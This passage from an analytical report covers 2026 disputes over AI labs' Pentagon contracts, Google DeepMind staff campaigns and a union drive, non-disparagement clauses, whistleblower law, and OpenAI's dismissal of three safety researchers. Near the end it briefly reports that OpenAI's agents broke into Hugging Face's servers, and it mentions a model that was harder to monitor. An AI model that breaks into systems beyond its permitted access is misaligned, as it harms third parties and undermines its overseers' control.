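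OpenAI says the document was a draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon removed it. The Pentagon also denies that any active contract contains the phrase. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received were marked as drafts. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, retracted this within hours, and later said it was not final. The matching section of the 27 February contract is blacked out.

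The missing text matters because a clause that rewarded fewer refusals would undercut OpenAI's case for its safety filters. If OpenAI's account is true, it turned down a Pentagon demand about three weeks before the deal that set off the wave of uninstalls, so pressure over that deal can't have been the reason it refused.

The second article, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), reports that the 27 February contract has a section on "System Oversight", also blacked out in full. The same contract places OpenAI engineers with military commands to help staff use the system. OpenAI had presented its engineers' presence as a safeguard, but it is not clear that people whose job is to make a system useful to a customer are the right ones to police it. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflects all three of its public limits, which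 is evidence that the limits are in writing but not that anyone is following them.

### Who moved OpenAI

Altman's message to staff is the best evidence that outside pressure worked. In it, he admitted that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Executives rarely make such admissions voluntarily, and Altman himself asked the Pentagon to reopen the contract, according to Axios. But his admission concerned haste and appearances, and he did not say that the first version would have allowed mass surveillance.

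Staff and outside experts probably decided what the amendment changed. Brown said the original language had left questions about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance, and the clause on purchased data directly addresses one of them. QuitGPT's organisers told Psst.org that they would end the boycott only once OpenAI's executives had stopped donating to Trump and to the industry's political funds, and the company had refused to allow mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The amendment met part of one of those demands.

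Customers may have mattered more for how quickly OpenAI responded. The Decoder credits both the employees who publicly questioned the deal and the users who moved to Claude, but their effects are hard to separate over a single weekend. Few users would have known about the contract without news coverage, and employees could see the public uninstall figures. The likely loss of revenue was small, so the app rankings and headlines probably worried executives more than the cancellations did. This would fit King's finding that boycotts work mainly through reputation.

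Lawmakers are the least likely cause. Neither Axios nor The Decoder credits them, and Congress had little chance of passing a law over a weekend.

The Pentagon's position made the concession easier. The Pentagon had just banned one supplier, and Axios reported that its deal with OpenAI seemed to be "on thin ice" unless the two sides dealt with the surveillance problem. Officials said they had no intention of spying on Americans, so by their own account the new clauses did not restrict anything they planned to do. One official told Axios that the added language proved the dispute with Anthropic was never about mass surveillance. A limit on weapons would have restricted the military more, and OpenAI is not known to have asked for one in the March talks.

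### Whether the buycott helped Anthropic hold out

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms two days before Claude reached the top of the app store, so the buycott can't explain the refusal. Amodei had already argued for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in a January essay. Claude was also gaining users before the public refusal. It ranked 124th in the app store on 28 January and had climbed about 100 places by 22 February.

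The new customers could still have made it easier for Anthropic to persist. A million people paying $20 a month would bring in $240 million a year, more than the total value of its two-year Pentagon agreement. But Hegseth's ban on contractors threatened much more than that agreement. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Businesses provide most of its revenue, so popularity with consumers could offset only part of such a loss.

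The buycott did not visibly harden Anthropic's position either. Amodei kept exchanging drafts with Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the talks, while Claude topped the rankings. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". Anthropic still kept its two limits and sued five days later. Other companies could see that the government had punished Anthropic and that consumers had rewarded it, and Google later signed a classified agreement of its own.

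## Google's Pentagon contract of 2026 and the DeepMind union

Google signed its classified agreement at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement reportedly lets the US military use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". That morning, 560 employees had sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter asking him to refuse, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Some staff had campaigned against a deal for two months without winning any visible change to its terms. Employees at Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, are now seeking union recognition.

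### Alex Turner's campaign

The fullest account of the campaign is *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026) by Alex Turner, a research scientist there who resigned over the contract. He did not know what executives said to each other, and he keeps one important conversation private.

Turner began with a different customer, the Department of Homeland Security. In January 2026 its officers shot dead two people, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies within the department. Google had already ignored a large petition about this. Turner concluded that it would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit either, because AI teams depend on a few stars who are very hard to replace. He thought ten such people, or perhaps even one, might be enough to change Pichai's mind.

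Turner chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project, who had publicly criticised immigration enforcement. In 2018 Dean had signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner reasoned that if Google accepted a contract allowing any lawful use, Dean would have to leave to keep his pledge.

In late February, when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, Turner began trying to stop Google from signing a similar deal. He posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel that drew more than 125 heart reactions, then wrote privately to the people who had reacted. Within a day or two, about 250 employees had signed a petition asking Dean to fight for them. Several senior employees signalled they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai. In March, Dean signed the staff brief supporting Anthropic in court. By Turner's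 account, he was the only Google executive to take a public stand.

Turner quotes a New York Times report from 18 March in which a former official said that the Google signatures on that brief had added to some officials' concerns that Google would back out, as it had in 2018. The campaign may therefore have delayed the deal. It may also have given Google a reason to accept weak terms, to show that it was now a reliable supplier.

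Turner thought that if Dean only asked for a better contract, Google might produce one that merely looked better. So he wrote a 25-page proposal with specific limits, which would have banned autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence. Dean, as chief scientist, would have appointed a review body to advise on government contracts. Google's cloud business would have held two of the body's seven seats, and the body could have delayed a deal by at most ten days. Executives could have overruled the body, but a yearly report to all AI staff would have recorded each time they did. They could also have dissolved it, after giving notice and disclosing any findings they had not acted on. Turner wanted to prevent a repeat of 2025, when Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Google could still have made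 such a reversal under his proposal, but it would have been more embarrassing.

Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner does not say what else they discussed. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Demis Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One of them referred Turner to subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months, and Google signed the contract before then.

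Senior managers had spent March assuring Turner that the leadership cared about these issues and would not accept a deal allowing any lawful use. He wrote a memo predicting that the leadership would accept one, because of Google's many government contracts and its exposure to monopoly cases. Whether or not the managers believed what they said, their assurances gave other employees a reason to wait.

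### The letter to Pichai

The employees who wrote to Pichai in April wanted Google to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google could not know how the military was using its models on a classified network, so refusing was the only way to be sure its models were not used to do harm. Turner signed the letter, although he would have preferred a narrower demand.

The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports more than 600 signatures, and a DeepMind researcher later told Fortune that the number had reached about a thousand. The first 600 signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Far fewer people signed than the roughly 4,000 who had opposed Project Maven in 2018, but the signers may have been more senior than that earlier group.

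The letter had little chance of working. It arrived in the morning and Google signed that afternoon, so negotiators must already have settled nearly all the terms. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of what the same letter could have achieved in February.

Google did not announce the deal to its staff, and Turner learned of it late at night from a group chat. The company told employees in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military and would continue to. The DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that the closest management had come to addressing their concerns was a memo on military partnerships that did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement. A spokesperson publicly defended the deal as access to Google's commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*.

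### What the contract allows

The known wording comes from The Information, a technology news site, and Google has not confirmed it. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes a passage in which both sides agree that the system is not meant for mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons, including choosing their targets, and "should not be used for" either unless humans have appropriate oversight and control. Google gets no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and must help the government adjust the models' safety filters on request.

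Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that "should not be used for" has no legal force. Under that wording, such uses would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, said that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person approves each strike between the choice of a target and the order to fire.

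Google's contract therefore includes both limits Anthropic had insisted on, but in a form nobody can enforce. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. OpenAI also says it kept control of its safety filters. But the public has seen only parts of either contract, and Bullock cautioned that unpublished sections of OpenAI's might undercut its assurances.

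The commitment on filters matches what the Pentagon was asking of every supplier. In a memo, Pete Hegseth demanded any-lawful-use contracts and told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints". Lawfare points out that this wording covers the safeguards built into a model as well as contract terms.

In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. So Google's reviewers could still stop a project that was plainly about weapons. But Turner points out that they have much less to judge under an any-lawful-use contract, because the military doesn't have to tell Google how it uses the model.

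### Whether a few irreplaceable people could have stopped it

The outcome doesn't settle whether Turner's theory was right. If Dean threatened in private to leave and Google signed anyway, the theory failed, but if he made no threat, it wasn't tested. Turner infers that Dean never made the threat, because otherwise the contract would contain at least some binding limits. But he is assuming that a threat would have worked, which is the point in question.

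In early August, Dean left Google after 27 years. Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis handed over the daily running of DeepMind at the same time, and that Alphabet's shares fell by around 5% on the news of both changes. That is more than ten times the average fall in King's study of boycotts, but a single day's movement is weak evidence, and investors were reacting to more than Dean's departure. Turner adds that Pichai had tried to keep Dean. This evidence supports the first half of the theory, that losing a few particular people would hurt Google far more than losing a hundred others.

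No public evidence ties Dean's departure to the contract, as Turner acknowledges. Dean was leaving to start a company, and DeepMind had other troubles that summer, which *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) reported a few days later. Even if the contract was part of the reason, he left three months after Google signed it, and the threat of his exit could have influenced the decision only before the signing.

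Relying on stars also has a practical problem, because a company can negotiate with them one at a time. Turner thought Google could break up a group of senior objectors by offering some of them retention bonuses of perhaps $15 million. He tried to avoid this by relying on one man, so the plan would fail if that man was unwilling. The Maven case also counts against the idea that only stars matter. Google gave way after thousands of signatures and about a dozen resignations, and no executive of Dean's rank is known to have threatened to leave.

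### Why Google did not give way this time

The biggest change since 2018 was the risk of retaliation. When Google let Maven lapse, the Pentagon found other suppliers, but in 2026 the government had just banned Anthropic from federal work for refusing the same terms. Turner warned Google's lawyers that if the company let this pass, officials could make the same threat against Google in every later negotiation. Beatrice Nolan reports that Google can argue refusing would have carried serious legal and business risks.

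Fear of punishment explains Google's decision to sign better than it explains the terms Google accepted. By Turner's reckoning, the Pentagon had given its suppliers until 8 July to accept the new language, so Google had ten more weeks to negotiate. Google also had leverage, because the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said avoiding dependence on a single supplier was a priority. Yet Google seems to have accepted less than OpenAI had obtained two months earlier.

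Google could also say that its rivals had already agreed. OpenAI and xAI had classified deals before Google did, and on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with such agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Other suppliers had also been ready to take over in 2018, so a refusal would have done no more to stop the military then than in 2026. But the contract posed less risk to Google's reputation in 2026, because the company that refused now stood out, as Google had over Maven. This fits King's finding that boycotts aimed at several companies at once win fewer concessions.

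Organising had become harder after Google closed many of its internal mailing lists. The DeepMind researcher told Fortune that some colleagues had never heard of the letter and many did not know about the deal. Turner used heart reactions to find supporters partly because he understood that Google discouraged organising in large channels. Still, he collected 250 names in about two days, so losing the mailing lists was probably less of an obstacle than the secrecy around the deal. Maven's opponents had three months to protest against a contract they knew about, and Google could end it by letting it expire. Most employees heard of the 2026 deal only after Google had signed it.

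Job insecurity is a less convincing explanation. Layoffs may have weakened tech workers, as Laura Nolan argues, and Google's staff are worried about them. In July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition for layoff protections with 4,500 signatures (ABC7 San Francisco, *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections*, 2026). But that is more signatures than the Maven petition had, so fear had not stopped Google's workers from signing petitions. According to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and its managers worry about people leaving.

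OpenAI had the same customer as Google and employed people in the same job market. It had also seen the government punish Anthropic hours earlier, but it reopened its contract within three days. The clearest difference is that OpenAI faced a weekend of customers deleting its app and headlines about it. Google's deal came two months later and drew far less attention, even inside the company. The DeepMind researcher suspected that Google was hoping "people have moved on". The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had announced its deal before formally signing it, and it won only a change of wording. Still, it suggests that a lack of outside support held Google's employees back more than a lack of numbers did.

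### The union drive

Some DeepMind staff in London had already begun organising in February 2025, when Google removed its pledge on weapons, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). They joined the tech branch of the Communication Workers Union (CWU), a British trade union. In May 2026, days after the Pentagon deal, those members voted by 98% to ask Google for *union recognition*, which means an employer accepts that a union bargains for a group of its staff.

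Only CWU members voted (Fortune, 2026), though several headlines described the result as DeepMind's staff voting to unionise. People who have already joined a union usually want it recognised, so we can't infer from the 98% what most of DeepMind's London staff want.

The campaign's demands included an end to military use of DeepMind's AI, the return of the weapons pledge and an independent ethics body, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*. The organisers also want staff to have the right to refuse work they find unethical, such as building technology that lets armies automate killing.

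Google turned down voluntary recognition on 20 May but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. The CWU, in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), presented the same news as a historic first. The talks went badly, and John Chadfield, the union's national officer for technology, said management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google says it acted in good faith and listened both to staff who wanted a union and to those who did not.

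### Sofia Liguori's resignation

In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who supported the union, left and went public. She had worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. While on maternity leave she learned more about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that when she returned in August 2025, she wrote to her team about Nimbus and asked to discuss it at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and she says the company deleted those containing the word "genocide", citing aggressive language.

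Liguori, who had signed the letter to Pichai, stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her farewell letter, which said she no longer believed DeepMind's technology would have "a net positive impact on society". Another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, had resigned earlier in October and told the BBC that Google's oversight of military uses was not meaningful or sufficient.

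Google told the BBC that it checks public-sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable-use rules, and that employees have channels for raising concerns. It changed neither contract, but within weeks it told UK staff that it would not enforce a contract clause against former employees who criticise the company. The resignation may also have helped the union. Current employees told Steinhorn that the bad publicity had made management more cautious about opposing them, though they support the union and may be overestimating the effect.

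### How a union can force recognition in Britain

On 12 November the CWU and a second union, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. The process has six steps:

1. The unions ask the employer for recognition in writing. The May letter gave Google ten working days to accept or take another step, such as agreeing to mediated talks, Computer Weekly reported.
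2. If the employer agrees to negotiate, the two sides have 20 working days, which they can extend by agreement, as Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains.
3. If the talks fail, the unions can apply to the committee, which decides whether the application may proceed. The committee accepts most applications, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026). When two unions apply together, the employer can argue that they will not co-operate.
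4. The two sides try to agree on the *bargaining unit*, the group of staff for whom the unions would negotiate. If they can't, the committee decides.
5. The committee can grant recognition without a vote if most of the unit already belongs to the unions. Otherwise it usually orders a secret ballot.
6. If the unions win, the two sides agree on a procedure for bargaining, or the committee imposes one.

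DeepMind's application is at the third step. As of 1 December no ballot had taken place, and the organisers expected one in the coming months. The fourth step could cause delay. The CWU's tech branch is also seeking recognition at the Wikimedia Foundation's British operation, where the parties disagreed about including managers. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) describes how that question alone led to a formal hearing. At DeepMind the unions want to represent about 1,000 people in product-focused roles, or 1,200 by Steinhorn's count, but Google might argue for a larger group in which the unions have less support.

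The Employment Rights Act 2025 made the ballot easier to win. Unions used to need a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40% of the bargaining unit, but the Act removed the second requirement. If 600 people voted in a unit of 1,200, a union would now need 301 yes votes instead of 480. The organisers hope that more than half the unit will vote, partly because a union that wins on a low turnout would have trouble convincing Google that it speaks for the staff. The Act also gave unions a right of access to workplaces. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google has since agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices.

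Winning union recognition is far from certain and can take a long time. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge, and the Central Arbitration Committee ruled against it more than a year later (*Recognition Decision*, 2026). The CWU and Unite had also made an earlier application over Google UK, which the committee listed in November 2025, but it had not led to a recognised union by May 2026.

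### What Google would have to negotiate

Google said in May that it had declined to bargain collectively "on pay, hours and holiday", Alliance News reported in *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). It now argues that the union could raise only those subjects. Google is right about what the union can compel. The law on statutory recognition, Schedule A1 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, defines collective bargaining as negotiation over pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to add other matters. Even if the union won the ballot, it could not legally force Google to discuss the Pentagon. Google would have to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but it would not have to agree to the union's demands.

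The union could press Google on military work indirectly, by giving up something on pay in exchange for talks about it, or by threatening to strike. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies could not withstand a strike because their systems need constant maintenance, though she did not think one was close. British law protects strikers only in a *trade dispute*, which covers matters such as the terms of employment. A strike over an employee's right to refuse certain work is more likely to qualify than one over Google's choice of customers, which might fall outside that protection, so the right to refuse is the more promising demand.

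But a right to refuse would do less to restrain Google now than it would have in 2018. The engineers on Project Maven were building software for the military, and could have stopped. The military now uses the same Gemini models as everyone else, so a researcher who improves Gemini's reasoning for students also improves it for target selection. DeepMind's staff would need a say over which customers get the model to prevent the military from using their work. DeepMind also has about a dozen offices in North America and Europe, and a British union could not stop Google from moving the disputed work to one of them.

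## Lab employees' freedom to warn the public

DeepMind's staff have won more freedom to criticise Google's military contracts after leaving, though they have not changed the contracts themselves. Google promised not to enforce a *non-disparagement clause*, which forbids current and former employees to criticise the company. OpenAI had dropped a similar clause in 2024, six days after a news article exposed it.

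These clauses affect safety because they help determine who can check a lab's work. When a company doesn't disclose skipped tests and overruled warnings, the public usually learns of them from staff. A DeepMind employee told the Washington Post that "often this is the only way that people find out about the harms", according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026).

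A non-disparagement clause can forbid someone from voicing the opinion that a lab is reckless, even if they reveal nothing private. An ordinary confidentiality agreement allows that criticism because it only protects secrets, such as a model's design.

### OpenAI's exit papers

Much of an OpenAI employee's pay came as equity, a stake in the company that *vests*, or becomes the employee's own, over several years. Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees exit papers that included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose equity that had already vested. The papers also barred people from mentioning that the promise existed, so outsiders had no way of knowing why former staff were quiet.

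Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly, refused to sign. He risked nearly $2 million by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Because he had not signed, he was free to disclose what OpenAI had asked him to give up.

Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox on 17 May 2024, the same week that two leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety team resigned. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and had not known about the provision. On 22 May Piper published company documents that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity, including the power to exclude them from the share sales where they could cash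 it out. Altman's signature was on some of the documents, which made his explanation harder to accept, although he may have signed without reading closely.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

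This is one of the clearest cases of outside pressure working. The company acted within a week, did almost exactly what its critics wanted and admitted fault, and no court or regulator is known to have been demanding the change. Anonymous whistleblowers did not complain to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, until July. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from reporting to federal authorities.

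OpenAI seems to have kept its promise. Former employees have often criticised it since, and there is no publicly known case of it cancelling someone's equity for doing so.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees, including Kokotajlo, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, four of whom still worked at OpenAI. They argued that labs know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell the public. They asked every lab to commit to four principles:

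1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those three bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
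4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if the lab had one, but wanted them to be free to go to the public if it didn't. A company that agreed to this would be letting an employee decide when its own procedures had failed.

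The labs have mostly adopted the easier principles. OpenAI had already met most of the first principle. On the second, it pointed to an anonymous hotline, and later in 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. A company hotline falls short of the signatories' request for a channel that also reached people outside the company and whose anonymity staff could verify.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company had never tied non-disparagement clauses to vested equity. But it had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that Anthropic had been removing these clauses since 1 June and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. The removals began nine days after OpenAI's letter to former staff, so the scandal at OpenAI probably prompted Anthropic to review its own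 contracts. Google DeepMind kept its clause for another two years.

None of the three is known to have adopted the fourth principle.

### From the letter to the law

The signatories needed promises from companies partly because the law gave them little protection. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, the risks these employees feared were not yet illegal.

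California first tried to fill the gap with SB 1047, a bill that included protections for lab employees. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 over its other provisions, but a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law on the most advanced models. Since January 2026, SB 53 has barred developers of those models from using contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers, and from punishing those who report them.

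The protection depends on who is reporting, what they report and to whom:

- **Who:** employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who comes across a safety problem doesn't qualify.
- **What:** a specific and substantial danger arising from a *catastrophic risk*, or a violation of SB 53 itself. The law sets the bar for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
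- **To whom:** the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to investigate or fix the problem.

The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This shift in the burden of proof may be the most important part of the law, because employees rarely have access to the discussions that led to their dismissal.

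Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened the safeguards critics had sought. Earlier drafts covered contractors and unpaid advisers, who do a good deal of the safety testing at AI companies. "Illusion" seems too strong, since the law covers most of a lab's own safety researchers, though it leaves out many other people who might see something wrong.

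SB 53 also gives no new protection to employees who warn the public, such as by going to a newspaper, even if they think the authorities are ignoring a danger. The letter's title called for a right to warn, and its third and fourth principles were largely about warning the public, but California enacted only a right to report to officials and managers. Legislators may have had good reason to stop there, because a journalist can't be bound to keep the details of a security flaw secret.

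Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would apply nationwide, include contractors, and cover reports that a company failed to respond to a substantial danger, even if no law was broken. Like SB 53, it would protect reports to officials and managers rather than to the press. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand the current proposals. A month later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) found that Congress had almost no chance left to pass any AI legislation before the November elections, though a few senators were still trying.

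OpenAI changed its contracts in six days, California took more than a year to pass a law, SB 53, and Congress has not passed one. OpenAI moved faster partly because it had to change only its own contracts. But a law is harder to reverse. OpenAI could put a non-disparagement clause back into its contracts, but under SB 53 it could not use the clause to stop safety staff from making the reports the law covers.

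### DeepMind's lifelong clause

Google DeepMind's researchers in Britain had to promise, as a condition of employment, never to disparage the company, even after leaving. Few seem to have thought about this clause until October 2026, when two researchers resigned over Google's military work and colleagues began checking their contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). One of the two, Sofia Liguori, made the clause public. She had been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but she told openDemocracy that "being sued by Google is different".

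Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Staff also petitioned managers to remove it. The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November. Google told the newspaper that it did not plan to enforce the clause against former employees, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google had begun leaving the clause out of new contracts but had not changed the old ones. That same week, an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce it against former employees who criticised the company, Breese (2026) reports in *‘Nice face of the devil’*.

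Steinhorn reports that by 1 December Google was also looking to amend existing contracts. Her article is sympathetic to the employees and includes no statement from Google about amending them, so the amendment is less certain than the promise not to enforce the clause, which Google gave to both the newspaper and its staff. People still bound by the clause may not want to rely on an executive's word, because a company can change its mind about enforcement. One DeepMind employee said that "if it's not enforceable", the clause's purpose must be "to basically intimidate people".

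Steinhorn attributes the change to Liguori's campaign. The timing supports this, since Google kept the clause for two years after OpenAI and Anthropic dropped theirs, then dropped it about two weeks after she went public. But her colleagues' petition and the Washington Post's questions also came between her resignation and the announcement, and the union drive gave Google another reason to avoid a fight with its London staff.

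British law had already weakened the clause. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employer can't use a contract to prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can include a report that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger. The law also protects some disclosures to the press, under stricter conditions. A DeepMind researcher who met the Act's conditions when revealing a serious safety failure could have defeated the clause in court. But criticism of a lawful military contract, which was mostly what Liguori wanted to talk about, might not have qualified.

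### Why these clauses were easier to change than military contracts

Google gave up the non-disparagement clause almost as soon as its staff objected publicly, but some of the same people could not get any of the wording of the Pentagon contract changed. The two decisions came within a few months of each other.

The most obvious difference is that the companies gave up little. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's equity, so it lost nothing it had been using when it promised not to. Google lost no customer by letting former researchers speak. A military contract has a government on the other side, and in 2026 that government had just punished Anthropic for refusing its terms. A clause in an employment contract binds only the company and its own staff, who were asking for the change, so nobody else had to agree. Jane McAlevey would expect workers to win a concession this easy for the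 employer to make.

The clauses were also embarrassing because it is hard, especially for labs that say they welcome debate about safety, to justify forbidding a researcher for life to criticise a company whose products affect everyone. Google can defend military work much more easily, because many people agree that a democracy's armed forces should have good AI. Google told the Washington Post that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", and suing a former engineer for criticising it would have undermined that claim.

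The companies' weak legal position probably mattered too, though more for Google than for OpenAI. The US National Labor Relations Board had ruled in 2023 that it was unlawful to offer most employees severance agreements with broad non-disparagement terms. Both companies would have risked losing in court, and a trial would have publicised the criticism they were trying to prevent.

The effect on recruitment is harder to demonstrate, because neither company mentioned it. At OpenAI, the threat to vested equity affected every employee's pay, including those with no interest in safety. Someone choosing between two labs would reasonably value a stake less if the company could cancel it later. Nearly all employees want to keep what they have earned, while only some object to military work. That may be why Altman's first response was about equity and not free speech. DeepMind's clause did not threaten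 equity, and Google took longer to act after the first public complaint than OpenAI had.

We can't separate these factors with only two or three cases, since they all point in the same direction. The labs gave up a penalty that applied mostly after people left, but kept their power over current employees.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In late September or early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

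When the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*), but it did not disclose the specific reasons. On 9 October it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

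The three gave their own account on 8 October, in posts online and in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each described a different reason for being dismissed:

| Employee | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said wrong |
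| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any, removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Reading an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes |

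They also denied leaking to The Information, whose 1 September article covered concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own work on the problem. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and said the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling, in NPR's words, "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). This suggests that contact with the evaluator was at least part of the complaint, which matches what Korbak says he was told. METR declined to comment.

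Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, so they could have broken a rule that nobody had applied strictly before. OpenAI may also have evidence it can't publish without inviting a lawsuit or exposing the information it accuses them of mishandling. But Korbak and colleagues say they received nothing in writing, and a company confident of its reasons could at least have explained them to the people it was dismissing.

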